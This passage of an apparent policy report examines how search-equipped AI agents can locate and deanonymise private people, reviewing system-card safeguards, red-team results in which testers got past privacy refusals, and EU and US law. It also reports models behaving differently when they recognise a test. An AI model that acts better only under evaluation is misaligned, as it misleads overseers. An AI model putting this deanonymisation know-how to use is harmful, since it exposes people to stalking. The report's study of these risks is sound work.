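OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. The agent used an early version of o3 with extra training in browsing. The privacy section describes a risk much like the one Chen and colleagues discuss under aggregated information. Addresses, phone numbers, hobbies and family ties may reveal little separately, but together they can give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. OpenAI was concerned that deep research would make such facts easier to assemble, even though they were already online.

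OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when that information was on the internet. For its deep research agent, OpenAI updated its policy on such requests, wrote new training examples, added a blocklist and began monitoring for abuse. It then measured how well the agent followed the policy on two sets of prompts.

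| | 55 prompts written by people | 200 synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| "Rails free" | 0.69 | 0.78 |

If each prompt was scored as a pass or a fail, the safeguards cut failures from about 61 of the 255 prompts to six. The harder set had only 55 prompts, so the true failure rate on similar ones could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. OpenAI does not define "rails free", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the blocklist. It also does not say whether the agent browsed during the test.

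A bigger limitation is that the scores measure whether the agent obeys a policy, not what it finds when it disobeys, which might be an office phone number or a correct home address. Nobody can calculate precision or recall from these scores, or tell how much browsing added.

Another test in the same card, PersonQA, comes closer, although OpenAI ran it to measure how often a model makes things up. It asks factual questions about people. Deep research answered 86% correctly, compared with 55% for OpenAI's o1 and 50% for GPT-4o. Some of its supposed errors were correct answers missing from the answer key. For example, OpenAI says the agent may accurately list more of a well-known person's children than the key does. The agent can therefore find newer family details than the testers had. Deep research differs from o1 in more than web access, so browsing alone may not account for the 31-point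 gap. The questions also cover publicly available facts, and the agent might do much worse on private people.

OpenAI also hired outside testers, known as red teamers, to look for ways around the safeguards. They tested categories including privacy and got past some refusals. One of them used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. A separate exercise compared how models with browsing handled requests for risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. The testers judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons and safer than the smaller o3-mini in 45%. The setup was realistic, but the rankings don't measure how often any of the models gave harmful help.

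### ChatGPT agent

Five months later, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent combined deep research with a browser that can act on websites and with connections to services such as a user's Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out a new rule that the agent must not search the web to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. A rule against only finding such data would still allow the agent to work out where someone lives from several pages that do not state it.

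OpenAI reports that the agent correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks, but does not say how many tasks there were or describe any of them. Other results in the card suggest that the score depends heavily on how hard the tasks were. On OpenAI's standard tests, the agent responded safely to 99.6% and 98.8% of requests in two categories of personal data. On a harder set of longer conversations, modelled on real use, it responded safely to 93.2%, about the same as o3. The rate of unsafe responses on the harder set was 6.8%, roughly six to seventeen times the rates on the standard tests. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the harder set, so 6.8% is not the failure rate in everyday use.

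A low failure rate is also less reassuring when the user can keep trying. If a model fails 1.5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords a request 20 times has a 26% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one, though a persistent user can learn from each refusal. OpenAI has since accounted for repeated attempts in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. An automated attacker gets a fixed number of tries, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

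For ChatGPT agent, human red teaming covered only biological risks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page take control of an agent. It no longer covered privacy, although the new product could do more than deep research. OpenAI also introduced tests that combined harmful requests with images, in six categories ranging from hate to attack planning. None of the six covered identifying where a photograph was taken or who was in it, although o3, from the same family of models, could already locate some of the DoxBench photographs to within California's legal radius.

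### When looking up the answer spoils the test

Developers sometimes have a good reason to switch browsing off during a test, because a model that can browse may copy a solution that somebody has posted online. OpenAI calls this contamination and gives the example of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. To prevent contamination, the company was working on blocking sites with answers and writing new tests whose answers appear nowhere on the internet. For some of ChatGPT agent's tests, OpenAI plotted only results from models without browsing.

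Blocking published solutions makes sense when measuring hacking skill, since a real target rarely comes with one. In a test of personal targeting, the same rule would leave out most of the danger the test is meant to measure, because the victim's address or employer is often already on a web page. A developer who applied it would block the staff directories and public registers that made earlier agents so accurate, and would test only what the model can do without them.

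Some pages still need blocking. Wen and Li's agent, for example, often found only the dataset that the interviews came from. A fair test would block pages that give away the source of the test and leave everything a real searcher could use.

Whether a model can browse during testing also affects its scores on tests unrelated to safety. With browsing, o3 answered 96.6% of the PersonQA questions correctly. OpenAI notes that this is higher than the score in o3's own system card, which came from testing the model without browsing. Anyone who relied on that card would have underestimated how much o3 could find out about people in a product with web search.

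### From the model to the product

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that several products use. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, such as filters and monitors outside the model, to learn whether the model itself behaved well. A good result is useful for every product built on the model, but a bad one may overstate the danger of a product with effective filters or understate the danger of one with powerful search tools that the test lacked.

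A second set of tests examines a model's actions as well as its final response. In some, the model could act through plugins, which connect it to other services. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in these tests, such as requests for help with violent attacks or fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of actions could catch problems that tests of answers miss. In Wen and Li's experiment, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved names that it left out of its answers.

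| Test | Were tools on? | Did OpenAI test the product as sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, personal data | Not stated | Unclear whether the blocklist was on |
| Deep research, catastrophic risks | Both with and without browsing | Tested the launched model and a version without its added safety training |
| ChatGPT agent, privacy-invasive tasks | Probably, since the agent can always browse | Not stated |
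| GPT-6 Astra, harmful requests in conversation | Not stated | No, left out safeguards outside the model |
| GPT-6 Astra, harmful requests to an agent | Yes, in at least some tests | Not stated |

The same model can be used in products with very different risks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists three ways to use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra: ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex, and an API that lets other companies build it into their own software. A company using the API can connect the model to a people-search database that OpenAI never tested it with.

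Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model would not show which dangerous requests each product blocks. The extra safeguards target only cybersecurity and biology. Desai and colleagues used Fable, the product with the extra safeguards, to identify anonymous peer reviewers.

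Newer models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model refuses to find someone partly because the request looks like a test, its score will overstate how often it refuses a real stalker. A model might recognize a test when the target is an invented person with no history online, which is another reason to use consenting volunteers.

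### How much the setup can change a score

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, show how much the software around a model can affect its score. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), which is higher than Astra's score on that setup but lower than its score on the adapted one.

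The gap of almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 does not apply to targeting, because that test does not involve finding people. But Chen and colleagues found an even larger effect in profiling when they moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from its ordinary web version to their agent.

The standard ARC setup is better for comparing models because it gives each the same conditions, while the adapted one is better for estimating the most a model can do. Assessors need that estimate for a dangerous ability because a determined user or a later product may have equally good software. OpenAI calls its tests of catastrophic risks a lower bound because better prompts or different software could bring out more ability.

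Developers can also misconfigure a test. OpenAI did this with HealthBench, a set of health questions, so it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores nineteen days after publishing the model's card.

### Which harms trigger a formal assessment

System cards report many kinds of test, but only some have fixed consequences for a release. OpenAI sets these consequences in its Preparedness Framework, which covers what the company calls severe harm. In February 2025, the framework had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk in every category as medium or lower after adding safeguards. By contrast, the deep research card gives no minimum score for the personal data tests.

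OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It omits persuasion, the earlier category closest to personal targeting, and neither the earlier list nor the new one includes personal targeting itself. Even the 2025 persuasion assessment did not address stalking well. OpenAI argued that deep research was ill-suited to mass campaigns because it was slow and had strict usage limits, but someone looking for one person needs only one report.

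The framework's focus on severe harm explains this choice. OpenAI's examples are mass casualties, attacks on military or industrial systems, and loss of human control. A stalker who finds one address doesn't cause harm on that scale, but small harms can add up across a popular product. If a product had 100 million users and one in 100,000 used it to find and hurt somebody, there would be 1,000 victims, and a test for catastrophes would not detect any of these cases.

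Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the latest card, which covers biological threats and autonomy under the policy's evaluations and cybersecurity in a separate chapter. The card's chapter on agents includes malicious influence campaigns, which can involve personalized messages but usually aim to sway many people rather than locate one person.

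OpenAI already considers a model's tools and access when it assesses cybersecurity risk. It rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level, because "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A similar threshold for targeting could require extra safeguards once a model with search can identify a specified number of private people at a specified precision.

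OpenAI has published new assessments when it gave models more tools. Deep research and ChatGPT agent each got their own system card and a full set of tests for catastrophic risks. When OpenAI released dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, it added an appendix about them to the model's card, which it had first published 26 days earlier. These were all OpenAI's own products. When another company connects the model to new tools through the API, OpenAI may not know what those tools can find.

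### Safeguards in the model, the tools and the account

Refusal training stays with the model wherever a company uses it. Its main weakness is that it depends on the model recognizing a harmful request. A stalker can claim to be looking for an old friend, and the first few questions may be the same ones a real friend would ask. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor when the danger becomes clear only from the wider conversation. Developers can also add instructions to a particular product, such as the privacy instruction from Ko and colleagues, which stopped nearly all identifications in their invented tables.

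Restrictions on tools apply even if a user tricks the model. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities, and deep research cannot visit arbitrary web addresses. The second restriction is meant to stop attackers from stealing a user's data, but it may also limit some searches for people. OpenAI doesn't say what deep research's blocklist contains, such as websites or names, or how many requests it stops. Blocking sites could have prevented many of Grok's answers if, as Dupré suggests, they came from address databases. It would not help when the same address appears on an ordinary page or in a file the user uploads.

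Other restrictions apply just before an agent acts. ChatGPT agent asks the user to confirm steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. In tests, it asked 91.0% of the time overall, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with rules set by users and a separate check before the agent acts. Confirmations protect users from an agent's mistakes, but they give the recipient of a threatening message little protection because the person who wanted to send it will confirm.

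Developers can monitor accounts over time and suspend people who break the rules. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Monitoring should work best against someone who looks up hundreds of people, because that leaves a pattern. A stalker may need only one successful search and may have the address before the company notices. Even a clear pattern can mislead, since a journalist checking the backgrounds of a hundred officials may look much like a fraudster. OpenAI's system cards for deep research and ChatGPT agent describe monitoring but give no figures for how much misuse it catches.

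Users can also ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. This could help someone who knows they are at risk, but the information would stay online, where other search engines and assistants could find it.

Any safeguard can also block legitimate work, but most published figures on this cover subjects other than targeting. Deep research answered 86% of harmless prompts on safety-related topics, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which pass some queries to a different model, took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests.

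None of these figures measures how often an assistant turns away someone who is trying to trace a lost relative, check a landlord or confirm a source's identity. To find out, a developer would need to pair such requests with harmful ones that ask for the same information, and report how often the model refuses each kind. In some pairs, it may be impossible to tell from the requests alone which one is harmful. Refusing more often in those cases would protect more potential victims, but it would also turn away more people with good reasons to ask.

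## What European and American law assesses

For most of the tests in their system cards, developers decide whether to include search. Laws can require such tests, but some apply to a model and others to a product built on it, the handling of personal data, or the sale of that data. Adding a tool can therefore require a new assessment under one law and have no effect under another.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

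The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model, while an assistant that connects it to search and maps is a system.

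The main measure for models is the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. Neither threshold depends on the model's tools. Tools matter only if a provider disputes the presumption; the Commission then advises it to describe the model's expected tool use, among other things.

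When one company builds a model and another connects it to search, the first remains the provider of the model, and the second normally becomes the provider of the new system. A company that does both has both sets of duties. If the company that built the model has clearly excluded it from the EU market, the company that connects it to search becomes responsible for the model too.

Otherwise, the second company becomes a model provider only if it modifies the model enough to significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Connecting a map tool uses no training computation, so it does not count as such a modification under this test, even though map tools greatly raised accuracy at 500 m in the experiment by Ji and colleagues.

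A lawyer could argue that such a jump is a significant change in capability, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind the courts. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so the argument would probably not persuade the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models.

The rules on systems could fill this gap, but many do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

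| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as policing | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2028 |

Finding a private person's address is neither banned nor itself listed as a high-risk use, though some police tools might qualify as high-risk. The bans that took effect this month suggest how lawmakers could write a ban on it. They cover sexual images of real people made without their consent, even if the system was not intended to make them. A provider breaks the rule if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. That test covers the model, its filters and the ways people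 are likely to get past them. A similar rule for home addresses would also have to cover search tools.

The supervisor also depends on the system's maker and platform. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems whose makers also built the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would handle a complaint about Meta AI on Facebook, while a national authority would handle one about a start-up's people-finder, even if both used the same model.

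### Tools in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary and does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter covers models rather than systems, but it requires providers to consider the software that others will foreseeably build a model into. Samwald and colleagues list both a model's ability to use tools and its access to them as possible sources of systemic risk. They also treat versions with different tools as versions of the same model, so a provider cannot leave out the version with search by calling it a separate product.

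Providers must test a model with tools equivalent to those they expect people to use with it. They must consider the integrations they plan, and any they know of for similar models unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model. Their tests must also draw at least as much capability from the model as likely misusers could. This would matter a great deal in a test of targeting, as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's web version and the agent built by Chen and colleagues showed.

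The Code also covers changes after release. A provider must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and new integrations into AI systems. If the provider is making the change itself, it must complete a full reassessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

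These duties work best when the provider adds the tool itself, because it must monitor its model in its own products but document other companies' integrations only as far as it knows about them.

### Whether personal targeting is a systemic risk

All these duties concern systemic risks, so they help with personal targeting only if such targeting counts as a systemic risk. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights, along with cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code covers fundamental rights less directly. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights, such as privacy, are among several broader types of risk to consider.

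The definition of harmful manipulation includes "personalised targeting" only as a means of distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It could cover a campaign that sends a different persuasive message to each of a million voters, but it would not cover a search for a former partner's address.

A provider could still identify targeting as a systemic risk under the heading of privacy. The risk would have to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Low costs make the last condition fairly easy to meet. The first is harder to meet, because open-weight models were among the best at identifying people in Wen and Li's experiment. Claude Fable 5.2's ability to name anonymous reviewers without tools is more likely to meet it, since that ability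 seems to be growing quickly from one leading model to the next.

The experts who led the drafting favour a narrow reading. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. They asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Personal targeting can therefore count as a systemic risk, but a provider could probably decide otherwise and still follow the Code if it considered privacy and explained its process to the AI Office.

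Signatories must also report a serious incident within 15 days if their model led, even indirectly, to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an assistant unlawfully gave out private addresses, that might count as such an incident even if its provider had never listed targeting as a risk.

### When a record counts as personal data

The AI Act leaves in place the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to the processing of personal data, whatever model or tool an organization uses. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, including inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation has the same special protection as a direct statement of it. A model's guess about where a named person lives is therefore personal data, even if the guess is wrong.

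Records without names are harder to classify. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller (the organization that decides why and how to process the data) or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Deciding which means qualify must take into account objective factors such as cost, time, available technology and technological developments. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court ruled that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

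In September 2025, the Court applied this test in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

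The Court ruled that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding really prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB held the key, so the comments were still personal data for the SRB, and it had to assess its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments. The case concerned the separate data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

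The Court also treated cross-checking with other data as a possible means of identification, so a recipient cannot consider only whether it has the key. Written comments may help identify a shareholder if they mention a business, a town or an unusual investment. In 2018 a consultant would have had to follow up such clues by hand, but an agent can now search for them in minutes. A coded file that might not have been personal data for a recipient in 2018 could therefore be personal data for that recipient now.

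The costs of identification that Recital 26 refers to have fallen far. In the Swiss location study, each correct name cost about $5. The volunteers had a 42% chance of being named, which is hard to call insignificant, and anyone can run an agent on a file once it is on the open web. Whoever releases a file cannot rely on what a search cost when they collected the data, because Recital 26 also refers to technological developments.

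The main argument against a wider reading is that a means must be reasonably likely to be used, not just available. A hospital's research partner may have no reason to identify patients, its contract may forbid it, and its computers may have no internet access. If a wider reading made almost every detailed record personal data, researchers would need a legal basis to use files that nobody intends to trace, and companies would have less reason to remove names. The agent also failed to name more than half of the Swiss volunteers.

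The case for treating data as personal therefore seems strong for detailed location traces or free text on the open web, and weaker for a file that one recipient holds under strict controls. A controller could test this by running an agent on a sample before release. It would have to repeat the test as agents improve, but it could not recall copies that others had already made.

The GDPR has a large gap for stalkers because it does not apply to what people do for purely personal or household purposes. It is unclear how far a private search for a former partner falls under that exception. The GDPR still covers companies that provide the means for such searches.

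### American laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. All three place their main duties on large developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
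| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by its developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same revenue figure. New York's legislature also moved its definitions closer to California's before the RAISE Act took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

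SB 53 requires large developers in California to assess catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Even a large number of stalking cases would fall far below the threshold, because each would be a separate incident.

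Two exceptions in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also matter for tools. The first excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which would cover most addresses that an assistant finds on a website. The second excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer could try to use the second exception when a people-search database supplied the address, but the argument would be weaker if the model had worked out whom to look for.

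### Rules for data brokers

Data broker laws regulate the businesses that supply many of the addresses. California's Delete Act defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to ask every registered broker to delete their data with one request to the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Since August, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, and they can be fined $200 a day for each request they ignore.

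Deletion makes a search less useful whether a person or an agent runs it, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the risk of a particular model. Some addresses would remain, because the law does not require brokers to delete public information such as property and voter records. The law covers only California residents, and brokers that never register will not receive deletion requests.

California also requires brokers to disclose whether they sold data to, or shared it with, a generative AI developer in the past year. These disclosures could show which companies buy the data in bulk, but not which assistants read it from a broker's public website.

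Protection elsewhere in the United States is patchy. Vermont, Texas and Oregon require brokers to register, but none of them has a deletion system like California's. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, passed in 2020, gave judges, prosecutors and police officers a right to have their home addresses taken down, but most other potential victims have no such right. In May 2025, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposal to regulate many brokers in the same way as credit reporting agencies.

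### One map tool under each law

Suppose a small company in Amsterdam pays to use a leading American model, adds a map tool and sells an app that works out where photographs were taken. It also has customers in the United States. The table shows who would have to reassess the risk.

| Law | The app company | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on models | No, because it has not retrained the model | Only if the new use materially undermines its case on systemic risk |
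| AI Act, rules on systems | Must check whether the app is banned or high-risk | No, because it does not provide the app |
| GDPR | Probably, if the tool creates or changes a high risk to people | Only for personal data that it processes itself |
| State laws on frontier models | No, because it has not trained a frontier model | Only for catastrophic risks |
| California's data broker rules | No, though it must register and delete data if it acts as a broker | The same |

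The GDPR comes closest to requiring an assessment of the app as people will use it. A controller must assess the effects on people before starting any processing likely to create a high risk, and must review the assessment if the risk changes. Processing photographs of homes together with precise locations could well count as high-risk.

The company might reply that its customers choose the photographs and are therefore the controllers, while it only processes data on their behalf. If a court agreed, the duty to assess the risk would pass to the customers. A business customer might carry out an assessment, but a private person using the app at home would probably not have to. The company's argument would be weaker if it kept the photographs to improve its own product.

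Connecting the map tool, which might take an afternoon, would be very unlikely to make the company a model provider under the AI Act. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations to pass the one-third threshold, enough to train a frontier model.

If the American developer instead added the same map tool to its own assistant, it would provide both the model and the system in the EU, and the AI Office would supervise both. If it had signed the Code and the tool materially undermined its case on systemic risk, it would have to finish a full reassessment before release.

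## Comparing the cases: model, tools or whole setting

Laws on models, products and personal data each assess something different, and none settles what a test of personal targeting should cover. The experiments are a better guide because some measured how much difference the tools made. The table compares twelve results, with a dash where there is no comparable cost figure.

| Case | Input | Model | Tools and data reached | Without tools | With tools | Cost per target | Does the design isolate the tools? |
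|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, easy images | Street or storefront photograph | Qwen3-VL-30B | Maps and zoom; a map database | 4.0% within 500 m | 33.1% | – | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | Frame from a YouTube video | GPT-5 | Search; open web | 50.5% within 1 km | 63.5% | – | Yes, but fewer than 100 images |
| Luo and colleagues | Street-level photograph | o3 | Search; open web | 16% within 564 m | 34% | – | Yes, but only 50 images |
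| Kim and colleagues | Professor's name and web page | GPT-4o | Search and navigation; university sites | 0.7% of students found | 99.0% | About 2 cents for contact details, with search only | Yes |
| Wen and Li | Invented interview | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | Search; open web | 15% to 28% named | 47% to 48% | – | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Name and affiliation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated search and reading; open web | 3.3 facts, 6.7% correct | 95.9 facts, 93.1% correct | Under $3 | Partly, because the procedure changed too |
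| Czybik and colleagues | Email address | Small local models | Up to five web pages | 5.9% clicked on generic emails | 10.4% on tailored ones | 3 cents | No, because the topics differed too |
| Lermen and colleagues | Edited summary of forum posts | A leading model | Search; open web | Not tested | 67% named | $1 to $4 | No |
| Ko and colleagues, AOL | Search history | Gemini | Browsing; open web | Not tested | 10 names from 40 histories | – | No |
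| Thees and colleagues | Artificial location trace | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Search; registers and other public pages | Not tested | 42% named | $2.24 | No |
| Ko and colleagues, Netflix | Two film ratings | GPT-5 | Code; 1,000 supplied records | Not tested | 79.2% matched | – | No |
| Desai and colleagues | Anonymous peer review | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 55% named | Not tested | – | No |

Five of these results come from studies that isolate the tools' effect. Three of the five concern photographs, and one concerns the students of a professor whom the searcher already knows. Only Wen and Li had models identify people from anonymous text both with and without search, and they used invented interviews. Lermen and colleagues, Ko and colleagues, and Thees and colleagues all tested searches on the open web but did not include a run without it. So there is least evidence about how much the tools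 contribute to searches that start with an anonymous record and end with a real person's name.

### Where tools change the answer

When an experiment was run both with and without tools, dividing the success rate without them by the rate with them roughly shows how much a test of the model alone would have caught. The result is under 1% for student names, 12% for the easy Chinese photographs, 47% for o3's street-level images and 80% for GPT-5's video frames. For the two open-weight models that read invented interviews, it is between about 30% and 60%. These figures do not measure how much of the success is due to the model, because part of it comes from the interaction between model and tools.

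Tools matter most for facts that are current, local or obscure, such as the members of a research group or the position of a shop. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) gives a smaller example, in which ChatGPT's deep research feature found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. A model would be very unlikely to remember such a detail, but it matters because some websites accept a pet's name as proof of identity when a user has lost a password.

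Tools matter less when the model already recognizes the answer, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with many of the peer reviewers, or when the user supplies the data, as in the Netflix test.

Tools can also mislead a model, which may depend on how precise the answer has to be. Ji and colleagues tried their map tools on photographs from IMAGEO, an earlier benchmark. The tools raised the share placed within 500 m from 1.1% to 17.8%, but lowered the share placed within 750 km from 65.8% to 47.4%. This made the model far more dangerous in the hands of someone looking for a particular house, although it became less reliable for identifying the country.

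Partial access may not make a model reliable. When GPT-4o could see only search excerpts, 94% of the student names it gave were still wrong, compared with 1% once it could open the pages. Errors matter more when the agent can act on them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this action amplification, in which a small mistake in reading or reasoning leads to a real action instead of a wrong sentence. A person may catch a wrong address in a chat, but an agent that sends letters or messages may contact whoever lives there before anyone checks.

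### How little research covers the combination

Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each one addresses. Only 5.8% addressed indirect inference, such as working out a person's location from an ordinary comment or photograph. Another 2.0% addressed leaks through agents and retrieved documents, and 0.2% addressed the use of search to gather scattered public facts about someone. The other 92% dealt with models that repeat their training data or with the exposure of users' chats.

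Of the 1,322 papers, 5.8% is about 77 and 0.2% is two or three. Many of the 77 study older problems, such as recovering a person's attributes from the numerical representation of a text. The 0.2% figure is the least certain, because GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and was right on 96% of a sample of 50. At that rate it would have misplaced about 53 papers, many times the number in the smallest category. The imbalance is too large for such errors to explain, but the survey leaves out journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, where more of this work may appear.

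A survey that gives each paper one label cannot show how many researchers have studied inference and search together. The shares add up to 100%, so each paper apparently counts once, as a study of either inference or search. But an agent that identifies a forum user does both, since it infers a city and a job from the posts and then looks for a person who fits. The field has also moved quickly since the survey, and nine of the twelve results in the table come from studies published in 2026.

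### Testing the model

A model is the most stable thing an assessor can test. Its weights stay the same until the developer changes them, while the products built on it may gain or lose tools every month. If the weights are public, anyone can attach any tool to them, and the developer can't take them back. In the most convincing version of model-level assessment, assessors therefore test the model with the best tools available, rather than on its own, and apply the result to the model in every product that uses it.

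The cases support this in two ways. Open-weight models were among the best at identifying people in Wen and Li's experiment, so a developer's choice to leave search out of its own product would protect nobody from them. And good tools do not make up for a weak model. On the easy Chinese photographs, Ji and colleagues found that GeoVista, a small model with Google search, placed only 0.3% within 500 m, compared with 20.9% for Gemini 3 Pro with Google's search and maps. (The comparison is not quite fair, because GeoVista had no maps.)

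A single score for each model would hide how much accuracy depends on the setup around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate in the profiling agent than in its ordinary web version. If the agent result became the model's rating, a homework helper with no web access would get the same rating as a people-finder built on the same model. The score would also change over time, because the best available tools keep improving while the model's weights stay the same.

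Adding a separate score for tools would not solve this. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating the risk of an AI system as it changes, shows the difficulty. It divides the total risk *R* into parts for the datasets, the hardware and the models:

*R* ≈ *R*(data) + *R*(hardware) + *R*(model)

The paper presents this as a deliberately restricted first approximation. It leaves out outside tools, human oversight and the setting of use, but allows them to be added as extra parts with interaction terms. In personal targeting, the interaction can account for almost all of the risk, which an estimate that only added the separate parts would miss. GPT-4o alone found 0.7% of the students and a browser alone would find none, but together they found 99%.

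### Testing the model with its tools

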